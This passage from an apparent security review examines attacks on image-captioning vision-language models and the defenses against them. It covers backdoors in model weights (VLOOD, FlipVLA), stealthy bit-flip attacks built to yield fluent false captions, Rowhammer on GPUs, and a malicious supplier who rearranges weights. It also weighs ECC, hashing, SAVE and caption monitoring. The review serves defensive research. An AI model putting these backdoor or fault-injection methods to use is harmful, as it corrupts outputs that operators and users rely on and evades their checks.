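| AnyDoor | 116.8 | 93.0% | 139.5 | 99.7% |
| VLOOD | 113.8 | 99.9% | 135.8 | 99.4% |

Ordinary captions lost at most six percent of their CIDEr score on COCO, so an operator who tested such a model on clean photographs would have little reason to suspect it. The study's own method uses a concept in the scene as the trigger, so nobody has to alter the photograph. According to the paper, this method can be as effective as those that add a visible pattern.

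*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents VLOOD, a backdoor attack that aims to insert a fixed target text into the caption while the rest still describes the picture. VLOOD gives the attacker much more control than BLADE does, but it requires influence over the model's training or the ability to distribute retrained weights. Flipped bits make the weights in memory differ from the file on disk, but a backdoored model may match its file exactly because the file itself is compromised.

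*FlipVLA*, an attack on robot models, installs a trigger through bit flips alone, which shows that training isn't strictly necessary. But when Zhao and colleagues adapted BadVLA, an existing training-based backdoor attack on robot models, to bit flips, its success rate was only 7 percent, compared with 90 percent for their own design on the same tasks. Training spreads weight changes over much of a network, and these are evidently hard to compress into a few dozen bits. No one appears to have tried this kind of attack on a captioner.

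### Testing both on the same captioner

None of these studies attacked the same captioner through both its weights and its images, and no published experiment that did so has been found. Haider and colleagues include no adversarial-image baseline, and because they did not publish their CIDEr scores, readers can't compare BLADE with the attention attack even roughly.

Publishing the scores would help the comparison, but the two sets of experiments would still differ in their photographs and language backbones. CIDEr would also understate some of BLADE's effect, because a caption can score well for shared wording even when a detail is false.

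A direct comparison could use BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B in int8 and 1,000 COCO photographs. Every run should use the same decoding rule and take the caption that the model ranks highest. The attacks need matching goals, as in this plan:

| Goal | Changes to the weights | Changes to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No flips, then 20 random flips | No change, then random noise of up to 8/255 |
| Greatest possible damage | PBS | Untargeted PGD with the same loss |
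| Fluent caption with a false detail | BLADE | Targeted PGD toward a caption with one detail changed |

Each attack would run at several strengths, such as 1, 5 and 20 flips and noise limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with the same computing time per photograph. The lowest limit is worth including because white-box attacks can succeed with very little noise. Liu and Lao cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of 1/255 put a web address chosen by the attacker into a VLM's captions.

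The scores should include CIDEr, to allow comparison with published work on adversarial images, and the share of captions that change. People who don't know which attack produced a caption should also mark the false statements in it. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error for a share near 50 percent would be about three percentage points, compared with ten for BLADE's 100 photographs.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with one attack for all photographs. A lasting memory fault affects every photograph, so it should be compared with a universal perturbation, not noise fitted to a single picture. The researchers would use, say, 128 photographs to choose one set of bit flips and one noise pattern, then test both on the 1,000 others.

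## Can these bits be flipped in real hardware, and what would prevent it?

Haider and colleagues and *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* both flipped bits in software. Anyone with permission to write to the model's memory can change any 20 bits this way. An attacker without that permission has to disturb the memory chip itself, and only some of its cells will flip.

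The best-known way to flip these bits is Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows. The chip refreshes every row many times a second, but a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh holds the wrong bit.

BLADE's output is a list of sensitive bits. To flip them with Rowhammer, an attacker would also need:

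- a program of their own running on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the captioner, for example because a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on it;
- knowledge of which memory addresses lie in neighboring rows, which Nvidia does not publish;
- cells that flip in the right direction, since a vulnerable cell typically changes only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0;
- a way to get the sensitive weights stored in exactly those cells;
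- memory without effective error correction.

Other methods, such as electromagnetic pulses or brief disturbances of the voltage or clock signal, usually require physical access to the device. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt intermediate values in small image networks on a microcontroller, having trained the networks to misbehave only when this fault occurred. The attack shows that a physical fault can be precise on a simple chip, but it corrupted intermediate values, not the billions of stored weights in a captioner.

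### Eight flips on a workstation card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers found eight flippable bits in four memory banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their method produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, the type of card Haider and colleagues used to run BLADE.

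The team then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. They could not choose which weight to corrupt, so in each of 50 attempts they moved the model by a random distance in memory, which put a different weight on the same flippable cell. When the cell held the top exponent bit of a weight, the most damaging attempt lowered accuracy from an average of 71.3 percent to 0.08 percent. Eight attempts were usually enough for nearly complete failure. Flipping a fraction bit changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

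Choosing the weight was unnecessary because flipping the top exponent bit makes almost any weight enormous. Int8 weights have no exponent. The positions and directions that Lin and colleagues published for the eight flips show what the same cells could do to int8 weights:

| Value of the flipped bit | Number of cells | Direction | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 to 1 | +1 step |
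| 16 | 1 | 1 to 0 | −16 steps |
| 64 | 3 | 0 to 1 | +64 steps |
| −128 (sign bit) | 1 | 1 to 0 | +128 steps |

Half of these flips would be large. The sign-bit cell could turn q = −5 into 123, but it would not change any positive weight, because the sign bit of a positive weight is already 0. An attacker who can't choose the weight would be making nearly random flips, and hundreds of random flips did little to the int8 robot models that Gao and colleagues tested.

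### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards have improved quickly. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new attack with GPUHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer.

| Attack | Graphics card | Flips per gigabyte | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host computer |
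| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host computer |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host computer |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host computer, even with error correction |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Control of the host computer |

GPUThor produced no flips on the newer cards tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in the A100 and other data-center processors. The attack has therefore been shown to work only on one generation of workstation cards, which cloud providers also rent out.

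The four later attacks corrupt page tables, the records that tell the GPU which memory belongs to which program. Flipping a suitable bit there can give the attacker access to other programs' memory. Finding and exploiting such a bit on the A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's flips and about a minute with GPUThor.

None of these four attacks targeted a captioner, but they offer a more plausible way to make BLADE's 20 edits than flipping the weights directly. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can set all 20 bits exactly, as Haider and colleagues did in software. That attacker could also replace the whole model or rewrite its captions, so the only reason to change just 20 bits would be to avoid detection.

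### Why one chosen bit is easier than twenty

Suppose an attacker without this access wants to flip one particular bit of a captioner on an A6000. At GPUThor's rate, about one memory bit in 75,000 can flip. The software that assigned memory in the GPUHammer experiment could shift a model in steps of 256 bytes, which gives about 200 million positions in 48 gigabytes. The expected number of positions that put the chosen bit on a flippable cell is

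200,000,000 / 75,000 ≈ 2,700.

If the attacker needs two chosen bits at a fixed distance from each other, the number falls to

200,000,000 / 75,000² ≈ 0.04.

Probably no position would work. For 20 bits, the expected number of working positions is around 10⁻⁸⁹. This calculation assumes that flippable cells are scattered evenly and that the model moves as one block. An attacker who could place parts of the model separately would have much better odds, but would have to succeed with each part and avoid flipping other bits. The calculation also ignores the need to flip each bit in the right direction, which makes every case harder.

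At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the expected number of positions for even a single chosen bit is only about 0.4.

Haider and colleagues note that earlier work used Rowhammer to flip single bits precisely, but that reliably flipping several specific bits remains difficult. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* gives the same reason for studying one flip at a time. The difficulty may not matter much for BLADE, because its drift score was about as high with one flip as with 100. If that result holds up in a run with a zero-flip control, an attacker would have little reason to attempt 20 flips.

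An attacker could also find the flippable cells first and then look for useful bits among them. The last two cross-attention layers of BLIP-2's Q-Former occupy about 53 million bits. At GPUThor's rate, about 700 of these would lie on flippable cells, and perhaps half would hold a value that the cell can change. BLADE tests 100 candidates per round, so several hundred would be enough for its search. DeepHammer, a 2020 attack on image classifiers, already took the flippable cells of a particular device into account. No one seems to have tried this approach on a captioner.

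### Is BLADE's damage an upper bound?

Haider and colleagues describe BLADE's results as an upper bound on the damage to meaning. This is fair for an attacker who uses the same search and 20-flip budget but might fail to flip some of the bits. The bound doesn't cover hardware faults in general.

A physical fault can change far more than 20 bits, including bits in values that BLADE did not alter. Each row of int8 weights depends on a scale, normally stored as a floating-point number. If a flip in the scale's exponent multiplied it by several thousand, every weight in that row would grow by the same factor. Haider and colleagues cite Flip-S, an attack on vision transformers that targets these scales. An operator might also run BLIP-2 in 16-bit format, where a single exponent flip can cause the kind of damage that GPUHammer did to the classifiers.

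The upper-bound claim is more convincing for captions that are fluent but false. Producing one requires a change of the right size in a suitable place, and a fault that the attacker can't aim is more likely to do nothing or to break the sentence. But a better search could still do more harm, so "upper bound" is too strong even for these captions.

### A supplier who rearranges the weights

An attacker can move the sensitive bits to where a fault is likely to hit, rather than aim more precisely. In *RegionAlign*, Wang and colleagues consider a malicious supplier who distributes a rearranged copy of a model. The weights keep their values and the model still works, but the sensitive weights lie together in one small region of memory. After someone deploys the model, the attacker or an accomplice with physical access aims a fault at that region.

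RegionAlign moves rows with large weights into the target region because, with int8 scales, a sign-bit flip changes a weight more in those rows. In one text-only model, the largest weight in the affected row was 0.11 in the original layout and 1.10 after rearrangement, so a sign-bit flip changed a weight by ten times as much. Of the 156 flips the search selected in the most favorable regions, 149 hit the sign bit.

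Wang and colleagues tested six language models and three VLMs in software, each on two tasks. Every target region held 4,096 weights. In the most favorable region, one flip lowered the score of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B from about 60 to below 1 on questions that require outside knowledge. On questions about text in images, its score fell from about 88 to below 1. Flips in the same region of the original model had little effect.

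These are the best cases for the attacker. In 39 of the 216 combinations of model, task and region tested (18 percent), 16 flips damaged the rearranged model noticeably more than both the original and a randomly rearranged copy.

The physical test was less successful. Wang and colleagues aimed electromagnetic pulses at the memory connection of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots and other devices, which held an int8 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Twelve of 2,500 attempts changed stored weights, but none hit the intended part of the model. A region of 4,096 weights is only about 1/370,000 of such a model, so 12 hits at random locations would almost never include it. The team's equipment could not time the pulses precisely enough to target the region.

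The pulses also changed between 8 and 112 weights at once, typically about four bits in each, and flipped zeros and ones about equally often. The software tests, by contrast, flipped only bits that the search had chosen. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a burst that flips dozens of bits inside the region would do more damage in a rearranged model. It still might, because many of the sign bits there would cause large changes if flipped.

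An operator can defend against such a supplier by comparing the supplied BLIP-2 file with Salesforce's public original. The comparison would reveal the rearrangement, even though both versions write nearly the same captions. This check isn't possible for an operator who buys a privately tuned captioner and has no original to compare it with.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with each small group of data bits. The usual type can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. ECC is optional on A6000 cards and normally off. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 data bytes, which takes up 6.25 percent of memory. They measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent in machine-learning programs with ECC switched on.

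ECC would work well against BLADE's scattered flips. The last two cross-attention layers of BLIP-2's Q-Former fill about 419,000 groups of 16 bytes. There are 190 pairs among 20 flips, so if the flips fall at random, the chance that any two share a group is about

190 / 419,000 ≈ 0.05 percent.

The hardware would then repair all 20 flips, and the caption would stay the same. BLADE may flip two bits of the same weight, which ECC could detect but not repair.

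GPUThor's flip rate is much higher, so several flips can land in one group. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, taking about a day per bank for each data pattern. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair. One group had three wrong bits, which the hardware treated as a single error. It then flipped a fourth, correct bit and passed on the corrupted data without a warning.

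A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so a captioning service would go down rather than produce a false caption. The attack caused about one such error per hour. At 18 minutes per reset, the service would be down for roughly five and a half hours a day. But the card takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, and the team used this interval to take control of the host computer when one of its memory protections was off. BLIP-2 would probably need more than 10 milliseconds to write a caption.

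Corrupting a chosen weight without triggering an alarm would take three flips in the same 16 bytes, and the tests produced only one such error. So ECC still makes direct attacks on weights much harder, although it no longer rules out an attack on the page tables. An operator can also watch the card's count of repaired errors, which should rise sharply during an attack, but according to Lin and colleagues the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

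Operators can reduce the risk further by not sharing a card between customers. Some Nvidia data-center cards can instead divide their memory so that no two customers' data share a bank, which prevents the kind of tampering in GPUHammer. This makes expensive hardware less flexible to use. Changes to the memory chips, such as counting how often each row is accessed, would address the cause, but operators can't add them to existing cards.

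### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

A checksum condenses a block of weights into a short number. Software computes it when the model loads, computes it again later and compares the two. The simplest checksum is a sum. For weights stored as 5, −20 and 100, the sum is 85. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight turns it into −123 and lowers the sum to −43, which reveals the change. If the attacker also flips the sign bit of the second weight, it becomes 108, and

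−123 + 108 + 100 = 85.

A simple checksum can miss two bit flips that cancel each other out. A cryptographic hash avoids this weakness, because finding a second set of weights with the same hash is practically impossible. Hashing takes more computation, and each full check still has to read the entire model, about 3.8 gigabytes for the smaller BLIP-2 in int8.

A hash can detect a flip but can't repair it. Gao and colleagues estimate that storing one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to an int8 model with 7 billion parameters. At the same ratio, the smaller BLIP-2 would need just under half a gigabyte.

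If the software checks the weights only once an hour, it could let wrong captions through for almost an hour. It could instead hold back each caption until it has checked the weights, which would be safer but slower.

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay by checking one layer while the next is running. It keeps a clean copy of the weights in the computer's main memory. After the GPU finishes a layer, the system copies that layer's weights back and compares them with the clean copy. If they differ, it restarts the calculation from that layer.

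SAVE also protects the intermediate results, which have no clean copy. It keeps the most sensitive ones in a part of the GPU's memory that is free of bit flips, a few megabytes on the hardware the paper describes. It checks whether the rest fall within the possible range and recomputes some of them on the CPU. On vision, robotics and decision-making models, SAVE preserved accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits and added less than 9 percent to the running time.

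The low overhead may not carry over to the part of a captioner that generates text. OPT reuses all its weights for each new token, and copying them back to main memory every time could easily take longer than the calculation. Checking OPT once per caption would add less overhead, but the software would have to discard the whole caption if it found an error.

SAVE is designed for accidental faults, such as those caused by radiation or unstable voltage in satellites, drones and cars. It relies on the copy in main memory being intact. An attacker who has used GPUThor to take over the host could change that copy too.

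Reloading the weights regularly is simpler still, since it requires no checksum. It removes every flip in the GPU's copy, including unnoticed ones. The captioner is unavailable during the reload unless a second copy takes over. Wrong captions can appear until the next reload, and an attacker who still shares the card can repeat the attack. Loading the model at a different place in memory would at least force them to find suitable cells again.

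### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Full protection takes memory and time, so several researchers have looked for the weights or bits that matter most. Gao and colleagues tested this on a robot model with about 7 billion parameters. The intact model succeeded in 90 percent of simulated attempts, and three chosen bit flips reduced this to zero. When they protected one early layer, which held 3.1 percent of the weights, the success rate was 80 percent after three flips and 60 percent after 100. When they instead protected a random selection of about the same size, the success rate was 10 percent after three flips.

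Gao and colleagues protected the layer by excluding its weights from the search, then repeated the search. The test was demanding because the attack could choose other targets, but the result assumes a perfect defense and doesn't include the overhead of running one.

The best layers to protect also depend on the model. For π0, which refines its movements step by step, protecting 14 percent of the component that generates them did not help. In BLIP-base, BLADE did at least as much damage through the other layers as through the last two cross-attention layers, so an attacker would probably target the other layers if only those two were protected. This is a reason for caution about Haider and colleagues' hope that their findings will help defenders protect the weakest parts of a model.

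Another option is to protect only the important bits of every number. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including language models, image generators and classifiers. In the common 16-bit format, the six lowest bits could go unprotected without noticeably reducing performance. The usual ECC scheme adds 12.5 percent to memory, and leaving the low bits unprotected would cut this to between 5 and 8 percent, depending on the model.

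Their design is for floating-point numbers in fast on-chip memory, and most of the tests corrupted intermediate results rather than stored weights. The same idea should still suit int8 weights, because attackers strongly prefer the sign bit. Protecting that bit alone would halve the largest change a single flip can cause, from 128 steps to 64, and protecting the top two bits would reduce it to 32. An attacker could respond by flipping more of the remaining bits, so the benefit would need testing against a new search.

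### Watching the captions

All of these methods protect or inspect stored numbers. An operator could instead check the captions, by rejecting text with high perplexity or counting how often the captioner repeats the same output. These checks take little compute and don't need access to the weights, but they only find captions that look unusual.

BLADE tries to avoid producing gibberish, so a gibberish filter should let through a caption such as "a man sitting on a bench". A hash of the weights would still reveal the change. The table shows which problems each check should find, based on how the check works.

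| Check | Gibberish after PBS | Fluent false caption after BLADE | Rearranged file from a malicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Usually | No | No |
| Hash of the file as delivered | Yes | Yes | No, until a fault changes a weight |
| Hash of the original developer's file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking individual weights for implausible values would also miss many attacks. A bit flip in an int8 weight can hardly push it outside its row's normal range, and RegionAlign's search accepted only flips that stayed within that range.

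An operator could also caption a few fixed test photographs at regular intervals and compare the results word for word with earlier ones. This would reveal a fault that affects many pictures but could miss flips chosen for one photograph. The comparison only works if the decoding rule and the arithmetic stay the same. A second VLM could compare every caption with its photograph, but this requires running another large model, and even strong VLM judges often overlook a single wrong detail.

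None of these studies tested a defense on an image captioner. Haider and colleagues present BLADE as a tool for developing defenses but don't evaluate one in their main experiments, and Wang and colleagues leave the defenses they list to future work. The lack of testing matters less for ECC and hashes, which detect changed bits regardless of how the model uses them. Only their effect on captioning speed is unknown. Selective protection needs a direct test because nobody has established which weights or bits must stay intact to keep a captioner's descriptions correct.
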